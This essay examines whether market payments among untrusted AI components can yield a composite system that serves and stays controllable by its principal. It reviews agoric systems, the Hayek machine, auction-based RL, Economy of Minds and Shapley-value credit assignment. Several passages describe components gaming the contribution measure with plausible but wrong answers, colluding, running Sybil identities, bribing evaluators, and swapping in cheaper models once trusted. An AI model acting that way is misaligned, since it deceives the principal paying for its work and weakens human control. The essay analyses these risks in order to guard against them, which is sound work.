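# Can market incentives among untrusted components produce a controllable composite AI system?

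## The proposal and the argument for it

A composite AI system combines the work of several components to produce its output. A component may be a model, an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) or an online service, and it is paid for its part of the work. The composite exists to serve a principal, the person or body whose goals it should pursue. Sometimes the principal owns every component, or trusts the one company that does. In the harder case, the components are untrusted, meaning that the principal cannot verify their inner workings, owners or motives.

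One proposal for making untrusted components useful is to pay them based on what they report and on each one's measured contribution, a number for how much the component improved the result. If the payment rule is a good one, each owner serves the principal by pursuing its own income, and no one has to vouch for anyone else. That might give the principal a system that performs well, but whether the principal could also steer or stop it is a separate question.

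### Why build from strangers' parts

A task often needs skills that different agents have. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on how general intelligence might emerge from networks of narrower agents, gives the example of a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue figures from them, another runs code to find trends, and a coordinating agent writes the summary. The paper argues that a frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses settle for cheaper models that are good enough, and a supply of specialists grows to meet the demand.

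Data and equipment are scattered too. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario in which research agents must compensate other organisations' agents for access to their simulators, instruments or datasets. Some people also want a composite system to have no single owner as an end in itself. In *Bittensor*, the white paper of the network of that name, Rao complains that a few large corporations control access to the best AI and that independent engineers cannot sell their work directly. Rao proposes a market "outside of a trusted environment", where participants score one another's models and a shared ledger pays out new tokens according to the scores. In *Incentivizing Intelligence*, Hu, Dawn and Shaabana present the same approach, which they say was inspired by the efficiency of financial markets.

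Most commercial multi-agent systems work very differently. *MarketBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as market participants, notes that commercial coding agents rely on a central scaffold, which is software that assigns subtasks, manages tools and decides when to retry. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends a similar arrangement to beginners, in which a lead agent creates and manages subagents. This approach also scales. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents all ran an early version of one model and used general tools, a shared database and layered safety controls.

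The better argument for a market is that it gives access to skills, data and machines whose owners will rent them out but won't hand them over. Size alone is a poor argument. A company running a thousand of its own agents doesn't need incentives to control them, because it picks the model, writes the instructions, can read the shared records and can shut an agent down. The owner of an untrusted component, by contrast, may swap the model behind it without telling anyone.

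That access makes cooperation harder. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports experiments on swarms of the company's Claude agents, finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they face long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A composite of untrusted components is made up of such peers.

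### From tin to software

The hope that payments could coordinate a system is older than computer science. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no one person has all the knowledge an economy needs. It is spread among individuals, such as the shipper who knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and much of it would be out of date or lost by the time a planner had collected it. Prices remove the need to collect it. If tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know whether a source of supply has failed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. They see a higher price and use less. Others turn to substitutes, then to substitutes for the substitutes, and hardly anyone in the chain knows what started it.

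Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, applied this to software. They defined an agoric system, from the Greek *agora* (marketplace), as a software system that uses market mechanisms. Its foundations let each program keep its information, access rights and computing resources to itself, or exchange them by consent. In their sketch, the owners of machines charge programs for storage and processor time. Programs pass these costs on to their clients, perhaps with a royalty added, and the final user pays the total. The owner of an idle personal computer could earn some money by renting it out. Miller and Drexler envisioned software that runs across many machines and serves "different owners pursuing different goals", which is essentially a composite system of untrusted components.

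Miller and Drexler expected small programs to be bundled together under central direction, because the costs of trading separately would far outweigh the benefits. They drew on the standard answer to Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why firms exist if markets coordinate so well, which is that advertising, negotiation, accounting and building trust all have costs. They predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". The team of 1,000 agents is a large island of this kind.

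The proposal needs programs that can trade competently. Miller and Drexler were encouraged by laboratory double auctions, markets in which buyers and sellers both call out prices. People with almost no information quickly reached the prices that economic theory predicts, and Spencer Star had achieved comparable efficiency with simple programs. Language models did worse when *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) put them in the place of the human subjects in classic experiments of this kind. Their markets converged on equilibrium more slowly than human ones, or failed to converge, and allocated goods less efficiently. This result covers one type of market and hardly refutes the proposal, but it means that a program able to write essays won't necessarily trade better than a simple one.

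Hayek's tin market differs from a composite AI system in a more basic way. The buyer of tin judges for himself whether it is worth the price, and he loses his own money if he judges badly. The principal of a composite often cannot tell which component improved the answer, so he has to rely on a formula for much of the judging. Hayek's economy also has no principal. It reconciles the ends of many people, and only they know how much each end matters to them. Miller and Drexler acknowledged the consequence for agoric systems: "the system as a whole will typically have no goals." A composite meant to serve somebody has to be given a goal, and in the market proposal the obvious place to put it is the payment rule.

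### Seven premises

In a small example, a principal wants answers to hard questions and can hire three components, each with a different owner. A and B are interchangeable solvers, so hiring both adds nothing over hiring one. C is a checker, which is useless without a draft to check.

| Components at work | Value to the principal |
|---|---|
| A alone, B alone, or A and B together | 60 |
| C with A, with B, or with both | 90 |
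| C alone | 0 |

The work costs A's owner 10, B's owner 15 and C's owner 5, in the same units as the values. Each owner knows its own cost, and the principal does not.

The case for governing these three by payment, spelled out in full, needs all of the following.

1. Someone can measure how much each component contributed to the result.
2. Pay for measured contribution makes useful work each component's own best choice. Economists call a payment rule incentive-compatible when honest work, or honest reporting, is each participant's best choice.
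3. The evaluators who supply the measurements report them honestly.
4. Components act separately. There is no collusion, which here means coordination among separately owned components to raise their joint pay at the principal's expense.
5. Each owner has one identity. Nobody runs Sybil identities, several accounts that belong to a single owner and pass for independent parties.
6. The measure tracks what the principal wants. Otherwise components can game it, raising their measured contribution without a matching gain for the principal.
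7. The principal keeps the power to redirect the system and to stop it.

If all seven premises hold, the composite serves its principal and remains under the principal's command, even though no single component deserves any trust. The conclusion follows well enough, but each premise is a strong assumption.

Measuring A's contribution is difficult even in a system this small. A's answer is worth 60 if B is absent and adds nothing if B has already answered, so the contribution has no obvious single value. The premise about best choices also assumes competence, because A's owner cannot choose well, or report a cost honestly, without knowing roughly what a task will cost and how likely A is to succeed. *MarketBench* makes the general point that a meaningful bid to do cognitive work requires self-assessment. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026)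 states that off-the-shelf language models are notoriously bad at judging their own chances and costs.

The argument needs a separate premise that evaluators are honest, because evaluators have interests too. If C's verdicts decide what A and B earn, C could sell them favorable verdicts.

The proposal must explicitly assume that participants act separately and that each has only one identity, because incentive compatibility usually covers only one participant at a time. It means that A does best by working honestly if the others don't change what they are doing. It does not rule out A and B agreeing to quote high prices, which would leave a principal who needs a solver with no alternative. If one owner secretly runs both, they don't even need an agreement. Rao concedes that plain peer scoring does not resist collusion, since the ledger cannot audit what is inside anyone's model. The white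 paper's fix tolerates some collusion but assumes that no colluding group holds a majority of the stake, the tokens that give participants their voting weight. Miller and Drexler warned in 1988 that a reputation system built on avoiding bad actors fails where new pseudonyms are easy to create.

If the principal can only measure whether answers look right, A can earn its money by writing answers that look right but are wrong. This can happen even when every other premise holds, including that the measurements are honest and nobody colludes.

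### Aligned is one thing, controllable another

A composite is aligned if its behaviour serves the principal's goals, and controllable if the principal can redirect, correct or stop it. Premises 1 to 6 all concern alignment, and the case for control rests on premise 7 alone. A system can have either property without the other. A and C might produce excellent answers for a year while the principal cannot stop them, which is harmless until the principal's goals change or an answer starts to do damage. Conversely, a system that the principal can reliably stop may do nothing useful while it runs.

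The argument that payment brings control is roughly right when the principal is the components' only customer, because the principal can stop the work by withholding payment or change it by paying for something else. The argument is much less convincing for a network like Bittensor, which pays participants in newly minted tokens, so they still get paid if a dissatisfied user leaves. *Virtual Agent Economies* adds that when agents answer to many users and organisations, perhaps nobody can see the state of the whole system.

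*Distributional AGI Safety* lists rewards for good behaviour separately from safeguards for slowing or stopping agents. These safeguards include circuit breakers, which slow or halt a market when risk indicators jump, and interruptibility, which lets authorised overseers shut agents down. The paper notes that stopping a distributed computation also requires keeping track of every subtask an agent has passed on to others. It still suggests that regulating visible transactions between agents may prove easier than aligning one opaque mind, which is probably the best reason to expect a market of components to be governable. But the proposed market admits an agent only after tying its identity to a verified legal owner, and it requires each agent to be individually aligned and interruptible. An agent that met those conditions would no longer be fully untrusted, so the paper gives less support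 to markets of untrusted components than to markets in general.

### Programs that survive and agents that scheme

"Self-interested" has two meanings in this literature, and the premise about best choices means something different under each. In many research systems, a self-interested component is a program that stays in the population if it earns and disappears if it doesn't, but does not look for ways to earn more. We will call these selected components. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes the agents in such internal markets as "not utility-maximizers but programs". The agents in *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) are also of this kind. They carry fixed bids and go bankrupt if they lose too much.

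Gemp and colleagues gave each of their agents a small bidding policy and trained it to earn a profit. In auctions where the winner pays its own bid, the policies learned to bid strategically by shading, which means bidding less than the job was worth to them and keeping the difference. Shading is ordinary business conduct, and the market still got tasks done. But a component that can learn to shade a bid could presumably learn more harmful tactics the same way.

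But selection alone can also produce exploitation. In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), a companion to their paper on agoric systems, Miller and Drexler point out that evolutionary game theory needs no assumption about motives. They describe Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, in which programs met repeatedly and chose each time whether to cooperate or cheat. The programs intended nothing, but cheats multiplied in a population full of naive cooperators. They died out only when they had used up their victims and met programs that retaliated. In the same way, if a payment rule has a loophole, components that happen to exploit it will multiply.

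A strategic component can search for loopholes, whereas selection finds only those that some existing program happens to exploit. A strategic component can also behave well until cheating would earn it the most. An experiment in which selected components behaved well is therefore weak evidence about strategic ones, especially about whether they would collude or game the measure.

In an open market, whether a component is strategic also depends on whether one looks at the program or its owner. Solver A may be a fixed program that does not represent profit, but its owner can read the payment rule and rewrite A to earn more. Miller and Drexler considered this an advantage of markets over biological evolution, because people who plan ahead design the variants that selection then sorts. A principal facing unknown owners should therefore treat even the simplest component as strategic, since the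 person who maintains it can act strategically.

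## Markets inside a single AI system

Since the 1980s, programmers have been building markets out of small programs, mostly to solve the credit assignment problem rather than to deal with distrust. One designer owns every component in these systems. A system may take hundreds of steps before it succeeds or fails, and it is hard to tell which steps helped. A market doesn't need a central judge to decide, because each component earns whatever the next one will pay for its work.

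### The bucket brigade

John Holland proposed the original scheme, the bucket brigade, in 1985. His systems consisted of simple rules, each of which could act when some condition held. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) describes the scheme as an auction in which the rules bid to work on the current state of a problem, and the winners pay their bids to the winners of the previous step.

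Suppose a planner breaks a question into parts before the solver and checker from the earlier example take over. Solver A writes a draft, and checker C corrects it. A correct final answer earns a reward of 90. The planner wins the first auction with a bid of 20, A wins the next with 50, and C wins the last with 80. No component acted before the planner, so its bid goes to the market's operator.

| Component | Pays | Receives | Profit |
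|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 20 to the operator | 50 from A | 30 |
| Solver A | 50 to the planner | 80 from C | 30 |
| Checker C | 80 to A | 90 as the reward | 10 |

The profits add up to 70, which is the reward minus the operator's 20. Everything the components pay one another cancels out.

If the final answer is wrong, it earns nothing. C loses 80, while the planner and A keep their 30 each, even if A's draft caused the failure. A single round can therefore penalize the wrong component, but repeated rounds correct this. If A's drafts lead to a correct answer only half the time, C receives an average of 45 for drafts that cost it 80, and it goes bankrupt. Checkers that survive will pay at most 45 for A's drafts. A then loses money because it pays 50 for the plan, so the planner has to lower its price. If A's drafts lead to a correct answer nine times in ten, checkers can afford to pay up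 to 81.

The system in this example measures only the final result, not A's contribution. Later components' bids turn that result into a price for earlier work. This saves a lot of measuring, but it relies on buyers being able to judge the quality of what they buy. If C cannot distinguish A's drafts from a worse solver's, it will pay the same for both.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000) say in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that Holland's own systems never chained rules together to solve interesting problems. They attribute the failure to unclear ownership. Many rules were active at the same time and usually shared the reward, so a rule could profit just by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action had done harm.

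### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum's Hayek machine, which first appeared in 1996 and is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, is a market of programs called agents. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* reported that prices came to estimate the future reward from using each agent, that the agent with the highest estimate acted next, and that a new agent could enter only if it was worth more than its direct competitors.

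In the version that Baum and Durdanovic tested in 2000, the whole problem belongs to one agent at a time. Only the owner may act on it, sell it or collect a reward from it. At each auction, every agent simulates its program on the current state, estimates the value of the state it would reach, and bids that estimate, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder pays the previous owner and takes over. The owner can keep the problem by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it would be paying itself. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, give them some starting capital and take a share of their profits, usually a tenth. An agent disappears when its wealth falls below its starting capital.

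These details rest on three principles: everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and money is conserved, so whatever one agent pays, another receives. An agent that makes a profit has therefore either brought in more money from outside or taken it from another agent. If trade is voluntary, an agent can take money only from agents that accept bad deals, and those go broke. In the long run, the survivors should be agents that help the system earn its reward.

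Baum and Durdanovic tried this on Blocks World, a standard planning puzzle. The system had to copy the leftmost of four stacks of coloured blocks onto the stack beside it, moving one block at a time and using only the other two stacks for storage. It received a reward only if the copy was correct when it signalled that it was finished. The agents began as random code. After about a week of training on a 450 MHz Pentium, the best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block targets. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried handled targets of at most eight blocks.

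Both figures depended on a hand-written function that counted correctly placed blocks. Without it, the Hayek machine managed about 50 blocks, still far ahead of its rivals. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and then stopped improving.

The agents developed a division of labour that nobody had designed. A few, which Baum and Durdanovic call cleaners, removed wrong blocks from the copy. About a thousand stackers each tried a different way of adding correct ones, and closers declared the puzzle finished. Bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the stacker that made the most progress usually won. Hundreds of agents could act in sequence on one puzzle, and the sequence was different for each puzzle.

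Baum and Durdanovic's control experiments probably matter more for composite systems than their records do. When they broke the conservation of money, the agents learned to exploit whatever created money and left the hard problems unsolved. When money drained out too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. In another variant, they chose the winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids, as some earlier literature had recommended. That system never solved a puzzle with more than six blocks. The good results therefore depended on quite exact rules, and slightly different ones could make the market fail completely.

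### A proof of optimality and its conditions

The case for the Hayek machine rested on experiments and an informal argument. Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that this kind of bidding would optimise the whole system's performance, and they set out to prove this for a modified market.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of a task in which each action yields some reward and moves the system to a new state. Each agent has a bidding policy and one fixed operation that it performs on the state if it wins. The right to act goes to the highest bidder in a Vickrey auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. This removes the reason for shading one's bid, because a winner that bids a little less still pays the same price. The winner's profit is

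profit = reward now + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later income count for less.

This rule does not conserve money. Suppose C bids 80 for A's draft and the next-best bid is 60. A receives 80 but C pays only 60, so the rule creates 20. C could bid 500 and still pay 60, which would inflate the apparent value of A's draft and lead A to overpay for the plan. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They propose including at least two agents for every operation. These clones value winning equally, so at equilibrium they bid the same amount, and the second-highest bid equals the highest.

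The theorem has two conditions:

- Agents trade under the profit rule above, with a Vickrey auction at every state.
- At least two agents share each operation.

Under these conditions, it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid its optimal Q-value, and each winner pays exactly what it bid. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. An agent's optimal Q-value is the total expected reward if it acts now and the system acts as well as possible afterwards. Because the best available action has the highest Q-value, the system follows the optimal policy when every agent bids this way.

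This result is limited because the market can have other equilibria. Chang and colleagues give an example with two agents, one that values winning at 1 and another that values it at 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing, while the second could win only by paying 100 for something worth 2. Neither has a reason to change its bid, so the worse agent keeps winning. A clone does not strictly rule this out, since it would face the same bid of 100, but Chang and colleagues argue that clones add competitive pressure while the agents are learning.

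In a task of limited length, the value of winning the last step is just the reward, so honest bidding there is best whatever the other agents do. That fixes the resale price at the step before, where honest bidding is then also best, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step. Honest bidding is the only equilibrium that survives this step-by-step elimination of worse strategies. However, each agent must still expect sensible bidding from all the later ones, and the theorem does not guarantee that agents who start out ignorant will learn to reach the equilibrium.

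In simulations they mostly did. One test offered four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the cloned agents' bids came closer to those values than the bids in any rival design. In another, the system had to move along a chain of states to reach a single reward at the far end, and the versions without clones failed to find the best policy. With clones, learning was fastest when the seller received the second-highest bid, the same amount the buyer paid, so payments balanced even while the clones' bids still differed. These simulated environments were tiny, though, with a few hand-specified actions.

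### Economy of Minds

In June 2026 Qi and colleagues revived the idea with language models. The agents in their system, Economy of Minds, all run on the same frozen model (its weights do not change) and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. The populations were small, with 10 to 17 agents, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, where part of the team works.

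At each step, every agent checks whether its wake-up condition holds. Among those for which it does, the one with the highest bid acts. Its wealth *W* changes by its bid *b* and any reward *r*, and the previous winner collects the bid:

winner: *W* → *W* − *b* + *r*  previous winner: *W* → *W* + *b*

Payments again follow Holland's rule, and the first winner pays the house. Each new agent enters with a fixed bid slightly above the highest bid among the agents it first competes with, so it wins its first auction and is tested at least once. Every agent also pays rent from time to time, so one that never acts eventually goes bankrupt and drops out. New agents come from exploitation, which mutates the prompts of the richest agents, and exploration, which rewrites the prompts of failed or poor agents to correct their mistakes.

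Frozen bids can still carry information, because selection acts on the agents that hold them. An agent that bids more than it earns goes bankrupt. One that bids too little makes a profit and produces offspring, which bid slightly more and take over its work. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up just below the value of the best available specialist. The proof assumes that the same situation keeps recurring, that its payoffs do not drift, and that near-optimal specialists always have some chance of appearing. A run of 30 or 100 training tasks can only approximate these conditions.

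They also tried letting the language model choose the bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth. The frozen bids worked best. Baum had similarly found that adaptive bidding could produce speculative bubbles.

For the tests, Qi and colleagues froze the whole trained population and switched off all payments, so the bids served only as a fixed order of priority. The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks: MATH, which consists of competition problems; a test of financial research on company filings; and a set of open-ended scientific questions. A "complete agent" is a single agent with the same model and access to every tool. GEA is another system of self-improving agents, without a market.

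| System | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH, Llama-3.1-8B** | | |
| Economy of Minds | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| Economy of Minds, rent ten times higher | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| One complete agent | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| **Financial research** | | |
| Economy of Minds | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| One complete agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |
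| **Scientific research** | | |
| Economy of Minds | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| GEA | 1.8% | 5.0% |

The headline result on MATH is a rise from 15.9% before training to 57.0% in the best run, above the complete agent's 51.9%. The mean is eight points below the complete agent. Qi and colleagues do not say what the MATH mean averages over. For the scientific questions, the mean covers checkpoints during training, and if the MATH mean does too, it would understate what the finished population can do. Even so, the evidence that a market of limited agents beats one complete agent at mathematics is thin. The complete agent's score is also an officially published figure for the model, so the two may not have been tested under the same conditions. With a second model, Gemma-2-9B, the trained population scored 45.1% against the complete agent's 44.3%.

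The system does better on the financial tasks, where even its mean score is above the complete agent's. But the test had only 20 tasks, and the auctions account for 4.5 points of the mean, less than one task is worth. Removing exploration lowered the score by 26.5 points, and removing exploitation lowered it by 19. Most of the benefit seems to come from breeding and culling prompts, and the evidence that the auctions help is much weaker.

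Two engineering tasks gave steadier results. In Cloudcast, agents rewrite a program to make data transfers between cloud regions cheaper. Economy of Minds averaged a cost of 673 over three attempts, with a best of 657. OpenEvolve, a single coding agent that improves programs by evolution, reached 930 with the same model and ten times as many iterations. A group of agents that made repeated attempts without market selection got no lower than 999. In the second task, mapping neural-network computations onto a chip, Economy of Minds achieved an average energy-delay product (energy use multiplied by running time) of 39.3, against 43.1 for a complete agent. It would be more convincing to compare a stronger model, a single model given more time and a population of agents, all with the same computing budget. According to John, the team is still planning such a comparison.

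Qi and colleagues also describe how the agents' working patterns changed. In an early scientific episode, agents for background knowledge, planning, execution, checking and answering alternated over ten turns. A later question took only three turns, although the population had grown to 14 agents. By then the executing agent's prompt included many of the checks that had once needed a separate verifier, and the verifiers stayed inactive because their wake-up conditions were not met. In another test, Qi and colleagues added a generalist with access to every tool to the financial specialists. The generalist multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single agent, while the number of specialists kept growing.

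### Many goods, with people as customers

In all of these markets, agents trade only the right to act on the whole state of the problem. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this a deep market and propose a wide market instead, which splits the state into many goods. An agent in a wide market values only its own inputs and outputs, just as a steelmaker can buy iron ore without pricing everything else in the world. Agents can therefore be simpler and more specialised, and many can work in parallel. With language models, an agent might bid to read part of a shared message, which would also show more precisely whose contributions others had used.

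They would also replace the reward function with consumers, who could be people with different preferences and who bid for the states they want. Prices are then worked out backwards from the consumers' bids. If an agent can turn one dataset into two charts, and each chart sells for 3, it can offer up to 6 for the dataset. With many goods and many stages of production, this calculation becomes the chain rule of calculus. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, uses the same rule to calculate how much each part of a network affected the result.

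Human customers would give a market of many agents somebody to serve, without anyone having to write down in advance everything that person wants. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also hope that markets will make AI systems easier to correct, because one could change part of a system by adding a trader that profits if the change is an improvement. They acknowledge that this claim still needs formal results. It also holds only if the incentives are already right, and a customer who cannot tell a sound report from a merely plausible one will bid for both. They suggest that language models could support markets in information, which might improve the human feedback used in training. This could help, but the customer would then have to judge the information.

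The proposal includes no experiments. Wide markets are also harder to run than deep ones. Some goods are useful only in combination and others can replace one another, so auctioning each good separately is inadequate. Finding prices that balance supply and demand is often computationally intractable, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume a procedure that finds them. It is also unclear how to divide a state that the agents can only partly observe.

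*Price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, a later post by one of the two, extends the comparison with neural networks by showing that in a simple chain of firms, where each firm adjusts itself to raise its own profit at the going prices, the adjustments are identical to ordinary neural-network training. The result assumes that firms take prices as given and never try to move them. According to the post, properly justifying its market dynamics would require game theory, with agents that pursue their own objectives and have budgets. The post also leaves open where the customers' preferences come from.

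### Why none of this tests trust

The internal markets are good evidence that limited programs can coordinate without a central planner. In the Hayek machine, a reward at the end of a very long chain was enough to sustain useful work near its beginning. The programs had no shared plan and did not need to understand one another.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about untrusted components, because none of their components was untrusted. The agents in Economy of Minds are selected components that cannot choose their bids. Those of Chang and colleagues are closer to strategic, since they learn to bid for profit, but each performs an operation that the designers fixed, so it can ask for too much money but cannot deliberately do the work badly. In every experiment, the researchers wrote the rules, could inspect every agent, and calculated the reward with an answer key or a simulator,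 so the agents had no judge to bribe.

Suppose instead that a stranger owns A. The owner is paid when C buys the draft, and C takes the loss if the draft later proves wrong. The owner can therefore earn a high price for A's drafts through careful work, then switch to a cheaper model that produces similar-looking ones. C will eventually stop paying, but by then the owner may have withdrawn the profits. Bankruptcy is a serious threat to a program that has nothing but its balance in the market, but an owner with money elsewhere loses only the remaining balance and may be able to return under another name.

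Cloning has a similar problem. It works because the two copies bid against each other, which the designer can easily arrange when it controls both. An outside owner who supplied both copies would have one of them bid nothing. If no other component could do the same job, the price would fall to zero.

Qi and colleagues discuss malicious agents and cartels, but only in theory. They define a malicious agent as one that always bids more than it can expect to earn, and show that it goes bankrupt. This definition excludes an agent that makes a profit while doing harm. They also show that a cartel dies out if every group of members that might survive loses money in its dealings with the rest of the market. A cartel that at least breaks even may persist or even become a monopoly.

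## Measuring what each component contributes

A principal who pays strangers directly needs a separate measure of contribution, because there are no later bids to set the price of earlier work, as there were in the internal markets. The two standard definitions are leave-one-out contribution and the Shapley value, which give different values for every component in the example of two solvers and a checker.

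### Leave-one-out

Both definitions use a function *v*, where *v*(*S*) is the value that a team *S* produces. In the example, *v* is 60 for any team with a solver but no checker, 90 for any team with both, and 0 for any team without a solver. The leave-one-out contribution of component *i* is the value lost when *i* alone leaves the full team *N*:

LOO(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

Without A, the team still produces 90, so A's contribution is 90 − 90 = 0. B's is also 0. Without C, the value falls to 60, so C's contribution is 30.

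The solvers look worthless because the calculation removes one while the other is still working. If both left, the value would fall from 90 to 0. Leave-one-out correctly shows that the principal can do without either A or B, but not that it can do without both. Using it to set pay is dangerous here because neither owner would recover its costs, and if both withdrew, C would have nothing to check.

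If B leaves for good, A's contribution rises to 90 − 0 = 90, and C's is still 90 − 60 = 30. The principal would owe 120 to a team that produces only 90. The last 30 units require both A and C, so each gets full credit for the same 30. Leave-one-out contributions can therefore add up to much less than the team produces when components can replace one another, or to more when they depend on one another.

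### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in 1953. If the components joined the team one at a time, each would earn credit for the value it added on arrival. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
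| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 20 |

The same calculation can run over teams instead of orders. With *n* components,

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every team *S* that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of components in it. *MeClear* (2026), which uses the formula to value an agent's stored memories, explains the fraction. The members of *S* can arrive before *i* in |*S*|! different orders, and the remaining components can arrive after it in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orders. Dividing by all *n*! orders gives the probability that exactly the team *S* is present when *i* arrives.

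The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to *v*(*N*), the value of the full team.
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every team get equal shares.
- Null player: a component that adds nothing to any team gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the total value is the sum of the values of two tasks, each component's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

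Efficiency avoids the 120-unit bill because it makes the shares add up to the total value, 35 + 35 + 20 = 90. A principal who pays the full Shapley values therefore keeps nothing, so in practice it would pay some fraction of them. Symmetry gives the two solvers equal credit.

These axioms don't prevent waste. B would add 60 to a team that had no solver, so it isn't a null player, and its owner collects 35 for work that costs 15 and that the principal didn't need. An owner may also be able to enter copies of its own component and collect several shares. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which uses Shapley values to divide a reward among language-model agents, therefore overstates what the axioms guarantee when it claims that they leave "no credit inflation or free-riding".

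The principal is best off hiring A and C, which produce 90 at a cost of 15. A component's marginal contribution to the existing team is more useful for making that decision. In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, Eslami (2026) proposes calling an agent only if its expected marginal contribution exceeds its cost. In the example, the principal would first hire A, which adds 60 for 10, then C, which adds 30 for 5, and would not hire B.

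Eslami tested this on simulated tasks with eight candidate agents. The procedure called about two of them on average and achieved 99.5% of the best possible net value, while calling all eight achieved 38.8%. The procedure's performance fell to as low as 66% when the value estimates were noisy or when the agents lacked diminishing returns. Returns may not diminish when some agents become more useful as others join, as checkers such as C do.

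### Contribution depends on the company and the test

When B leaves, A's Shapley value rises from 35 to 75 and C's falls from 20 to 15, although neither component has changed. A component's Shapley value depends on the rest of the team, so its owner cannot know what it will earn without knowing which other components will take part.

It also depends on assumptions about how the team works. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a workflow makes some agents' actions depend on others'. C arrives first in two of the six orders in the table, even though it cannot check a draft that doesn't exist yet. If we average only over orders in which both solvers arrive before C, each component gets 30. This moves 10 units from the solvers to the checker. No experiment could determine which version is right, so whoever writes the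 payment rule has to choose.

*Agents that Matter* (2026) finds similar sensitivity in teams of language-model agents. Measuring credit by removing agents, one by one or in groups, assigns most of it to roles that the structure cannot do without, such as the orchestrator that hands out the work. Which agents matter most also changes with the objective. An orchestrator may deserve a large share, but deleting it doesn't show whether its owner did anything that a cheap standard model couldn't do. Substituting the cheap model and measuring how much worse the result gets would be more informative for setting pay.

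A component's measured contribution also depends on the tasks in the test. C adds nothing on questions that A always answers correctly, but it may be worth more than A on questions that A often gets wrong. A principal who measures contributions on one mix of questions and then uses the system on another will pay the wrong amounts, even if every measurement was accurate.

### The cost of exact values, and the noise in estimates

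An exact Shapley calculation needs the value of every possible team, and *n* components can form 2ⁿ teams, counting the empty one. Twenty components can form more than a million, and the principal would have to run each team on the whole test set. If the components are sources of training data, each team may also need its own trained model. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids the extra training by reconstructing a team's scores from models trained on each source separately, but an exact calculation still has to evaluate all 2ⁿ teams.

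The usual remedy is for the principal to sample some random orders and average what each component adds in them. A adds 0, 60 or 90 when it arrives, with a standard deviation of about 36. Sampling is unnecessary with only six orders, but this spread shows how imprecise the estimates can be. After 100 random orders, the estimate of A's 35 would typically be off by nearly 4 units, and reducing the typical error to 1 would take about 1,300 orders.

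Better sampling helps somewhat. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which estimates the value of each of an agent's tools, tests the agent with each tool removed in turn and then with random combinations of tools. With eight tools, it needs about 130 evaluations instead of 256. *SkillShapley* (2026) chooses combinations whose results can be used in several comparisons, and on small budgets it gets closer to the exact values than standard sampling methods do. But even if a method halves the number of evaluations, that number still doubles with each new component.

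*AgentSHAP* also shows how much a tool's score depends on the choice of *v*. It measures each answer's semantic similarity to the answer the agent gives when it has every tool. A tool that leads the agent to a wrong answer could therefore earn a high score, because removing the tool changes the answer.

Even a single team's value is uncertain, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose *v* is the percentage of test questions that a team gets right, and a large team scores about 90. The principal would need roughly 7,000 questions for each version of the team to distinguish a component that adds one percentage point from one that adds nothing, if the two versions make their errors independently. Using the same questions for both versions reduces this number, but small contributions still take many questions to detect, and most contributions in a composite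 of many components are probably small.

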